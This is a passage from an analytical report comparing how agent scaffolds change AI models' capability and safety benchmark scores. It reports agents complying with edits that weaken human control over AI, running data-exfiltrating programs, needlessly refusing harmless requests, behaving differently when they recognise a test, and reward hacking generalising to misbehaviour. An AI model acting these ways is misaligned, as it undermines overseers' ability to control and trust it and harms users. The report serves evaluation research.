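Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, covered far more kinds of work, with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They tested eight models, with three attempts per task. Each model ran in a common scaffold, Terminus-2, and in its maker's own product, such as Codex for the GPT models. A regression that adjusts for benchmark difficulty gives each model and scaffold a coefficient on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficients span 0.451 across models and 0.087 across scaffolds, so the range for models is 5.2 times as wide.

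That ratio also depends on which models and scaffolds were compared. The models run from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, a much wider spread than among leading models. The comparison also covers eight models but only four scaffolds, and a larger sample tends to have a wider range. But eight draws from a bell curve have, on average, a range only about 1.4 times that of four draws, so sample size explains little of the 5.2. A more important limit is that no model ran in another maker's product, so the comparison can't show, for example, how a Claude model would do in Codex.

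*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran every pairing of ten models and seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, average scores in the best and worst scaffolds differ by 5.0 to 9.5 points, and for Qwen3.8-27B they differ by 39.2 points. The scaffold Nanobot comes last for six of the ten models. Without it, the gap shrinks to about 4 points or less for five of the first nine models, which is close to what Liu and Han found. But Kimi-K3 still scores 60.0 in Claude Code and 69.5 in OpenCode.

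The Qwen result clearly shows an interaction between model and scaffold. The model scores 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, it made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, 68 of them to a file-reading tool. Other models used the shell to read files in Goose and continued. In other Qwen runs, the agent regained access to the files but never wrote the required output.

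The size of the scaffold effect also depends on how tasks are scored. Yao and colleagues give partial credit for finished parts of a task and separately count the tasks that were fully completed. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average score, and that score varies little between scaffolds, but its share of fully completed tasks varies by 9 points. Yao and colleagues also tested whether choosing a scaffold for each model helps, using some of the tasks to choose the scaffolds and the rest to measure the benefit. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this raised full completion by about 2.6 points and changed the average score by no more than 0.14.

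Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. The clearest differences were in whether an agent answered at all. The share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points, while scores on questions that the agent answered in every scaffold usually differed by 2 to 6 points. In the ZeroClaw scaffold, a Qwen model hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations.

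Jason Starace ran a pre-registered study on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Starace fixed the analysis before seeing the results, so that nobody could pick the most striking comparison afterwards. According to Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, the study compares three scaffolds and five models and finds that a single model's score differs by up to 28 points between scaffolds. Liu and Han add that the study directly tests the interaction between model and scaffold and finds it statistically significant.

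In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of a run, and found that adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. Model rankings also often changed between scaffolds. On GAIA, two models kept their order across two scaffolds only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

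This analysis holds price constant, so it measures value for money. A scaffold that reaches the same score for less money counts as better here, but its score in a capability report would be the same. Most of the scaffolds also ran on a single benchmark, against one general-purpose scaffold, so the result mainly compares specialised scaffolds with that one.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds each group chose. Yao and colleagues publish the average score of every pair, which makes it possible to split their variance twice, once for all ten models and once without the two weakest, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B:

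| Data | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Yao and colleagues, all 10 models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Yao and colleagues, 8 strongest models | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Wang and colleagues, 5 open-weight models | 58% | 12% | 30% |

The scaffolds are the same in the two middle rows, but the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance rises from about 0.55 in the first to 0.96 in the second. A share of variance therefore applies only to a particular selection of models and scaffolds, and there is no general figure for how much scaffolds matter.

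This also bears on the thesis of Zhang and colleagues, which they say an experiment could refute by finding more variance between models than between scaffolds on long tasks, with models of comparable ability. Wang and colleagues found more variance between models on all four kinds of medical task, but a defender of the thesis can reply that their models were not comparable. For the eight strongest models in *Harness-Bench*, the two variances are about equal, which is consistent with the thesis as cautiously worded but does not support a ratio like 7.8. Zhang and colleagues also admit that there is no independent test of which models are comparable, because the leaderboards that might settle it depend on scaffolds too.

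Weaker models seem to depend more on the scaffold. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores vary less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Wang and Huang report an extreme case with small models that run on a laptop. Over four models and 18 tasks, the average score was 0.886 in their own scaffold, Mingbird, and 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 in three others. With the smallest model, 53 of the 54 attempts in the other scaffolds stopped within two minutes, out of a budget of at least ninety. Mingbird does not treat a task as finished until its checks on the output files pass, and a small model that stops early clearly needs such a check. Still, Wang and Huang built the winning scaffold, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

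The adapter, the code that links a scaffold to a benchmark, can affect a score more than either the scaffold or the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Scores in the study differed by up to 27.4 points across five scaffolds, and a poor adapter could produce a spread about twice that size. A company that installs a scaffold properly would never see the lower score.

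A single setting can have a similar effect. Both large coding and office comparisons pair Qwen3.8-27B with OpenCode, but Liu and Han find OpenCode 8 points behind Claude Code on this model, while Yao and colleagues find it 3 points ahead. The tasks and versions differ, so there may be several reasons, but the most likely reason for OpenCode's deficit in Liu and Han's study is a low output cap. Yao and colleagues set the output limit to the maximum that each model supports. If the cap is the reason, the 8-point deficit comes from an adjustable setting rather than from OpenCode itself.

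Many published differences also come from single runs. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged configuration on SWE-bench Verified gave scores that spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores vary more with only 45 tasks. If a rerun changes the outcome of 6 of them, each equally likely to go either way, the two scores typically differ by about 5 points. Even a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only half the time. With 445 tasks, a test detects a difference of 5 points four times in five.

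A second run is needed even with more tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Had Liu and Han made only the second run, they would have reported a scaffold effect. *Harness-Bench* has one run per pair, so chance affects the values in the last column of its two table rows by an unknown amount.

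The choice of scaffold can matter more on long tasks, but mainly when the agent reaches a limit on context or steps. Wang and colleagues built a test scaffold in which they could switch off single components. When they switched off automatic summaries, a Qwen model's history overflowed in 67 of 72 attempts at browser tasks, and its success rate on those tasks fell by 39 points. The same change made no clear difference on the shorter clinical calculations. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, agents in the minimal scaffold often found a plausible repair and then ran out of their 50 steps. Liu and Han also saw mini-SWE-agent overflow on long tasks, but mostly on tasks that the same model failed in the other scaffolds too, so the overflow caused few additional failures.

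Training may be another source of interaction. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on attempts made in one scaffold lose up to 29 points in another. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's models benefit from such training in Claude Code, where they did very well on one benchmark. In Liu and Han's experiment, however, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

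### What a score from one scaffold supports

Suppose the company's model repaired 70% of issues in mini-SWE-agent, and the company wants to use it in another scaffold. The four models that Liu and Han ran on the larger set give a rough idea of how its score might change. Their scores changed by −1.8, −1.4, +1.6 and +2.0 points between mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code, and by −4.7, −9.2, +1.8 and +0.3 points between mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode.

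If we treat these four models as a random sample and assume that such changes follow a bell curve, the 95% range for a fifth model is about 63% to 77% in Claude Code and about 49% to 85% in OpenCode. Both ranges are wide because they are based on only four models. The average change between mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code is close to zero, but this offers the company limited reassurance because its one model could change by several points in either direction.

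The estimate applies only to mature scaffolds with working connections, on tasks like those in the experiment. A model can do far worse in a scaffold whose tools don't suit it, as Qwen did in Goose. A short trial in the new scaffold would reveal a failure of that size, although 45 tasks are too few to detect a loss of 5 points.

Rankings carry over between scaffolds when the gap between the models is large. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 36 of 45 in every scaffold and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at most 15, so their order is the same whichever of the three scaffolds is used. For models a few points apart, a ranking from one scaffold is weak evidence of the ranking in another, so the company should compare them in the scaffold it will use, with at least one rerun. It should also measure the cost there, since one scaffold can cost three times as much as another with nearly the same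 pass rate.

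## Experiments on safety: one model tested directly and inside scaffolds

Many published safety scores come from a model tested without a scaffold. The evaluator sends a question, the model answers, and a scorer marks the answer as safe or unsafe. An agent built on that model works under different conditions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured what happens to these scores when the same models answer the same questions inside a scaffold.

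### Four benchmarks in four configurations

The six models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick, all in their versions of February 2026. They answered 2,617 benchmark items in four configurations:

- Direct: one call to the model, with the item as the user's message.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. Its tools are a calculator, a notepad and a search over the text of the question.
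- Critic: the model answers, a second call to the same model checks the answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the model may then revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the item into sub-questions, separate calls called workers answer them, and a final call called the reducer combines the answers.

"Safe" means something different on each benchmark. BBQ tests social bias with questions about short passages. Some passages don't contain the answer, and then "unknown" is the right choice. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the sycophancy items, a user states their views and then asks for the model's opinion, and the safe answer doesn't simply agree. These three benchmarks are multiple-choice. The last one combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests that the model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound harmful.

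Gringras registered the hypotheses, the analysis and an equivalence margin of 2 points before collecting the data. Parts of the plan changed later. For example, an addendum replaced the items first registered as a sycophancy test, because they turned out to measure factual knowledge. The final analysis covers 60,112 scored answers. It has no sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro, because the answers collected for that test came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

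On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% in map-reduce. The 90% intervals for the change from direct answers are −1.2 to −0.3 points for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the critic, so both pass the equivalence test. Map-reduce lowers the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 items.

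The averages conceal larger changes on single benchmarks, shown here in percentage points relative to direct answers:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these twelve changes pass the equivalence test: ReAct on the first three benchmarks and the critic on the last. The critic passes on average because its loss on BBQ nearly cancels its gains elsewhere, so it would fail with a different mix of questions.

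The critic's loss on BBQ probably comes from too much caution. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, while the share of correct "unknown" answers rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it did not. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only the instructions for reviewing the answer. Strong warnings about bias lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, while strong warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy for all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. A few sentences in the prompts can therefore give two scaffolds with the same structure different safety scores.

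Map-reduce's gain on XSTest and OR-Bench is also hard to read as an improvement in safety. GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement. But the share of harmful requests that Llama 4 refused also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. The benchmark has 375 requests that a model should answer and 125 that it should refuse, so a model that refuses less often can score higher while becoming less safe.

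### How map-reduce lowers the score

Suppose a BBQ-style passage mentions two people waiting for a bus, and the question is which of them is bad with computers. The options are the first person, the second person and "cannot be determined". In map-reduce, one worker might receive only the sub-question "Which of the two is more likely to struggle with computers?" Without the "cannot be determined" option, it may pick a person. The reducer receives the full question and its options along with the worker's answer, and it may choose the same person.

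To check how often the options go missing, Gringras recorded the calls in 150 map-reduce runs. The text the model had to split contained answer options in 75 of the runs, but only 8 of the 423 worker calls contained any.

Another experiment put the options back into every worker's prompt. Five models answered the same 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, and this is how many answers were safe:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
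|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options therefore explain much of the loss for some models and none of it for Llama 4. This attribution is approximate because the repaired version also included an instruction for the workers to consider the options, which may have had its own effect.

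Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. When five models reasoned at length about a question without splitting it, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same items, map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 points.

The name of a scaffold design is a poor guide to its effect. In a small trial on 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 points, or two items, with a map-reduce scaffold built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents. In the LangChain version, the workers also saw the original question.

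### The effect of question format

A multiple-choice test shows the model the possible answers, but users of a real agent usually ask open questions. To measure the difference, Gringras gave five models 220 items in both formats. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, served as a comparison. The scores are percentages of safe or correct answers:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
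|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Changing only the format thus moves these scores by about 5 to 20 points. It can also change which model looks safest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus leads by 75.0% to 60.0% when the questions are open-ended.

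These differences include the effect of the scorer. A program scores multiple-choice answers by reading the chosen letter, but a language model has to judge open answers. If that judge is lenient, open answers will look safer than they are. An automated check of 30 open BBQ answers found no sign of leniency, but having people rescore them would be better evidence.

A scaffold can also change a score by causing scoring errors. In a trial of commercial agent toolkits, the scoring program looked for a capital letter and sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for the model's answer. Agents built with one toolkit wrote long answers, which triggered the error, while agents built with another replied with a single letter. The two toolkits appeared to differ by 48 points on a test of factual recall, but the gap fell to 15 points after Gringras corrected the program.

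Map-reduce probably lowers the BBQ and TruthfulQA scores because the workers answer an open question without seeing the original options, and the reducer then has to fit their answers to those options. The open format alone doesn't explain the drop, since open questions raise both scores. Consistent with this explanation, when all three workers received the full question, 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers were safe or correct, exactly as many as without a scaffold.

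### Opposite changes on the same items

On sycophancy, map-reduce hardly changes the average. The results for single models, in percent of answers that do not give in to the user's view, look very different:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
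| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

With about 500 items per model, a rough calculation suggests that changes below about 6 points could be due to chance. The changes for Opus and Llama are far larger and go in opposite directions. Applying the map-reduce result from one of these two models to the other would have given an error of 35.6 points.

One possible explanation is what each model writes into its sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in the sub-questions for 50.4% of items, and Llama for 25.8%. Across the five models, the final answer agreed with the user in 74.6% of cases with such a mention and 60.3% of cases without one. But the experiment didn't control which items got a mention, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

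A simpler possibility is that map-reduce adds noise, which tends to pull very high and very low scores towards the middle. That fits the results for Llama, which started lowest and rose, and Opus, which started highest and fell. It does not explain why the middle is near 30%, or why GPT-5.2, which started second highest, did not fall.

### Whether one overall safety score is reliable

A developer might want to average the four benchmarks into a single safety score and use it to decide on a release. Gringras estimated how well such a score would separate the models if the scaffolds and benchmarks were replaced by others of the same kind. The measure is the generalizability coefficient, which for four configurations and four benchmarks is

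*G* = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model, scaffold)/4 + σ²(model, benchmark)/4 + σ²(rest)/16]

Each σ² is a variance. σ²(model) measures differences between models that persist across scaffolds and benchmarks, and the other terms measure differences that appear only in certain scaffolds, on certain benchmarks or in certain combinations of the two. *G* is 1 if all the differences between the models' overall scores persist in this way, and 0 if none do.

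The estimate is 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance between the overall scores would reflect lasting differences. Most of the rest comes from models that do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Testing with more scaffolds and benchmarks would raise the estimate only slowly, to a predicted 0.51 with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks.

But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, which covers everything from useless to very good, mainly because the calculation includes only five models. The estimate also depends heavily on the data, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy items. These results give a developer no good reason to rely on an overall score, though they do not prove that one is worthless.

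Scaffolds explain only 0.5% of the variance in individual answers, while benchmarks explain 15.1%. The scaffold figure can hide large effects because it averages over changes in opposite directions. For example, DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varies by 47.5 points across the four configurations.

Other limits of the study are harder to quantify. It tests for bias, flattery, misconceptions and needless refusals as stand-ins for the harms that matter most, such as help with weapons or deliberate deception, and the results may not carry over to those. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small ReAct and critic effects are no longer statistically significant. The agents also did very little. The ReAct agent called a tool in only about a quarter of its runs,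 and no tool could change anything outside the conversation.

### When the agent can change files

*Boiling the Frog* tests agents that do change things. In each scenario, a simulated office worker gives the agent a series of requests. Most are harmless, such as correcting a number in a policy file, but at some point the worker asks for a change that weakens a safeguard, such as removing the rule that a person must approve a software release. Across nine models, Bisconti and colleagues found that the agents made 44.4% of the unsafe changes requested.

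Bisconti and colleagues then moved four of the models from the benchmark's simple scaffold into agent products. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that the agent carried out:

| Model | Benchmark's scaffold | Other scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 91.0% in Hermes, 91.0% in OpenClaw |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | 21.8% in Hermes, 23.4% in OpenClaw |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 24.4% in Claude Code |
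| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 3.8% in Codex |

Three of the four models behave much as before. Haiku's failure rate rose by 4 percentage points, or about six more failures in 156 scenarios, which could easily be chance, especially as each scenario ran only once. The OpenClaw figure for Gemini is less certain than the others because it combines an incomplete run with later repairs.

GPT-5.3 Codex seems to become much safer in Codex. To check this, Bisconti and colleagues use a measure that also counts useful work:

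safe agency = (share of harmless tasks done correctly) × (share of harmless tasks with a file change − share of unsafe requests carried out)

A negative difference in the second bracket counts as zero. An agent scores zero if it never edits anything or if it carries out every request. GPT-5.3 Codex scores 68.5% in the benchmark's scaffold and 0.6% in Codex, where it rarely made the harmless changes either. Its low failure rate there is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in a Codex set-up that could edit the files properly.

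An overall rate can also hide a type of request that nearly always succeeds. GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.3 Codex carried out between a fifth and a quarter of all unsafe requests, but they carried out every request to weaken human control over an AI system. Across all nine models, the average success rate for that category was 93.3%.

### Recognising a harm and avoiding it

A direct question usually makes the danger obvious, so a refusal shows that the model recognises it. An agent has to notice a harmful step during ordinary work and not take it. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that models fail on requests about human control because these look like routine office edits, and a model may not recognise what the edit would do.

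They also compare Claude Haiku 4.5's results in agent scenarios with its results on a text-only benchmark. Attacks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded 8.9% of the time on the text-only benchmark and 40% of the time in the agent scenarios. This is only a hint that the model's refusals transfer poorly, because the two benchmarks use different requests and attacks. A proper comparison would put the same request to the model in both settings.

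Earlier research points in the same direction. Gringras reports that Andriushchenko and colleagues, who built the AgentHarm benchmark, found leading models surprisingly willing to carry out openly malicious tasks as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. According to Gringras's summary, safety training did not prevent this misbehaviour once the models moved from chat to agentic tasks, and safety tests with chat-like prompts did not detect it. If safety training and testing both use only chats, good results show that the training worked in chats, but not whether the model will behave safely as an agent.

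A scaffold can also make a harm harder to recognise by spreading it out. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, divided harmful requests among several files and in some conditions had sub-agents (separate model calls that each handle part of a task) read them. Across five models and 11 conditions, the results depended strongly on the model, so adding sub-agents is neither safer nor more dangerous in general. Qwen3.6-Plus resisted in every condition. Gemma 4 was more vulnerable when a single agent read the files, but it scored near zero in all conditions with sub-agents, apparently on a scale where higher means less safe. DeepSeek V3.2 reached a mean score of 0.591 in one of the conditions with sub-agents.

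### Correct results from unsafe programs

An agent can also cause harm without a harmful request. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary jobs, such as removing personal details from a document. Each agent could choose among three programs with similar names. All three produced the same correct output, but one also did something forbidden, such as sending the original document elsewhere. The agents could read each program's code before running it, and every experiment ran in an isolated environment.

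In the first experiment, all 180 outputs were correct, but the agent ran the unsafe program in 27 cases. All 27 were among the 60 trials in which that program was listed first. Moving it down the list reduced the failure rate from 45% to zero. A repetition gave nearly the same pattern, with 17 failures in 60 trials when the program was listed first, one when it was second and none when it was third.

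Xu and colleagues also prove that no scorer can find such failures from the output alone. If a safe run and an unsafe run have the same request, input and output, a scorer that sees only these three things can do no better than guess which is which. The evaluator therefore has to record which program the agent ran and what the program did.

Agents often failed even after reading the dangerous code. In the trials where the unsafe program came first, the agent had already looked at the code that showed the danger in every failure without special instructions. When Xu and colleagues told the agents to compare all three programs before choosing, failures fell from 27 in 60 to none.

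They then tested this instruction in eight different agent configurations with two fixed models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7 Plus. Failures fell from 69 in 192 trials to 14 in 192. These totals show that the instruction helps on average across the configurations, but it may not help in every one.

The instruction's benefit did not carry over to new kinds of task. On two tasks outside the main benchmark, the agents ran the unsafe program in 26 of 60 trials without the instruction and 25 of 60 with it. With real public software packages, failures fell from 36 to 26 in 162 trials, a drop that could be due to chance. Hiding the dangerous code deeper in a program's files made the instruction less effective.

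The strongest evidence that safety results may not transfer comes from the seven model releases that did best. They never ran the unsafe program when they could choose among three programs, but they ran it in 55 of 175 trials when Xu and colleagues offered them only that one. GPT-5.6 Sol ran it in 3 of 25 trials and Kimi K3 in 14 of 25. Their perfect record depended on having a safe alternative, which a company's own environment may not always contain.

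### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it notices it is being tested. Gringras cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which finds that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Test results may therefore not transfer to real use even if the model, the scaffold and the tasks stay the same.

Suppose the company's coding agent writes outside its repository in 0.1% of runs that look like a test to the model and in 2% of runs that look real. If the model takes 90% of the test runs for a test, the evaluator will measure

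0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

If every run looks real to the model in deployment, the true rate is 2%, about seven times the measured 0.29%. Reweighting would correct the estimate if the evaluator knew which runs the model had classified as tests, but the evaluator can't directly observe this. More runs of the same test would only measure the 0.29% more precisely.

A capability test has a similar weakness if a model deliberately does badly on it, but the usual worry with most capability tests is that the evaluator has not brought out the model's full ability. In a safety test, a model that recognises that it is being tested and behaves well produces the result everyone hopes for, so nobody has an obvious reason to look further.

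Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by removing the most obvious clues. The system prompt in *Boiling the Frog* describes an ordinary office assistant and never mentions safety or testing, and the requests in *SINGED* contain no hint about security. A model might still find a small folder of invented company files suspicious. To check whether suspicion changes the agent's behaviour, an evaluator can run the same tasks in a plainly artificial environment and in a copy of the company's real one. If the agent misbehaves more in the realistic copy, the artificial test understates the risk. Equal rates would not rule the problem out, because the model may treat both environments as real or recognise both as tests.

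### Predicting the direction of a change

Gringras's registered hypotheses are a rare test of whether an expert can predict how a scaffold will affect safety. Four of them concerned single benchmarks, and only the prediction that the critic would reduce sycophancy came true. The prediction that scaffolds would produce more "unknown" answers on BBQ held for the critic but not for ReAct. Gringras also expected the critic to cause more needless refusals, but their rate rose only from 30.9% to 32.0%, which could be chance. The last hypothesis predicted no change on TruthfulQA, but the critic raised the score by 4 points and map-reduce lowered it by 19.

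Knowing a scaffold's general type or the average over other models is therefore not much help. Looking at what the scaffold passes on is more useful. The map-reduce losses were largest on two multiple-choice tests where the workers did not receive the answer options, and they shrank for four of five models when the options were restored. An engineer could have found the missing options by reading a few worker prompts before running any benchmark, but could not have known that restoring them would recover 91% of the loss for Opus and none for Llama.

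Some results were similar across scaffolds. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite carried out more than 90% of unsafe requests in all three, and GLM 5.1 stayed between 20% and 24%. A result as bad as Gemini's is a good reason not to use the model for such work without further protection. The company needs more evidence before it carries over a good result, because a model can score well when the scaffold blocks ordinary edits, when a safe program is at the top of the list, or when the test is recognisable.

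## Estimating what a model could do in an untested scaffold

In an argument from inability, a developer claims that a model is safe to release because it cannot do some serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network on its own. The evidence is a set of failed attempts, but a model that fails in one scaffold may succeed in another. After release, other people can put the model into scaffolds the developer never tried.

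Evaluators push the test score as high as they can, then check that it is still well below the level that would worry them. This margin leaves room for later improvements by others.

### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

The easiest way to raise a score is to improve the prompt, for example by including solved examples or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its safety policy, reports that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked such basic techniques, though it considered them unlikely to have seriously underestimated what its models could do.

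Tools can also make a large difference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model 26 times its size, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge.

A prompt or tool that gives the model enough help supplies the ability instead of revealing it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single French words. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of its ability, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. This distinction matters less for an argument from inability. If an attacker's scaffold includes a public list of known security holes, the target network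 is equally exposed whether the knowledge came from the model or the list. The evaluator should therefore give the model whatever an attacker could easily obtain.

An attacker can also try more than once. The formula for violations over many steps applies here too, with *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 92%. But the average success rate alone can't predict this gain. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task, ten attempts at each will solve about 40 of them. If it always solves the same 5 tasks and never the other 95, it will still solve only 5. The evaluator therefore has to repeat each task and record the results for each one separately.

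The formula also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. This is easy for an attacker whose login succeeds, but an error in a long technical plan may appear only when somebody carries it out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters by letting models submit multiple answers within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, further submissions raised the share solved by 25.2 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Even without that feedback, a question counted as solved if any of the answers was right, so in practice someone would still have to pick out the right one.

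Splitting a token budget across several short runs can also raise the score. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten runs instead of using one long run, the share of exam questions solved at least once rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, it rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems in ten short runs than in one long run. Because neither method always scores higher, an evaluator who wants the highest score has to try both.

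### Larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also compared the usual budget on each benchmark with a much larger one. Six models worked in one simple scaffold with compaction, and these are their average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
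| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. On that benchmark, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while most of the later ones kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the progress from one model to the next.

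The results on computer security matter most for arguments about dangerous abilities. Ten models attempted 71 exercises in which an agent must find a secret text inside a vulnerable system. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so their scores at that limit are lower bounds, and a developer cannot claim that the unsolved exercises are beyond the models' ability.

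Larger budgets helped less in other experiments. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, another set of security exercises. Doubling the limit made almost no difference, so reaching a limit does not prove that the limit caused the failure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with the budget, though unevenly. On a benchmark of defensive work, agents often used a larger budget for more searches after they had missed the decisive clue.

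*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) offers an explanation for such ceilings. Its agents trained other models. Extra tokens improved the results on easier tasks, but on harder ones the agents used them to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. A flat curve is therefore good evidence that more tokens won't help in the same scaffold, but a scaffold that made the agent reconsider its strategy might still raise the score.

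### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Commercial coding products are obvious candidates for a better scaffold because their makers have put so much work into them. METR, which measures the abilities of leading AI models, compared two of these products with its own scaffolds in a February 2026 note. It used the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

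METR's ReAct scaffold is a simple loop of actions and results. In its Triframe scaffold, one call to the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals. After testing Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, METR ran Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

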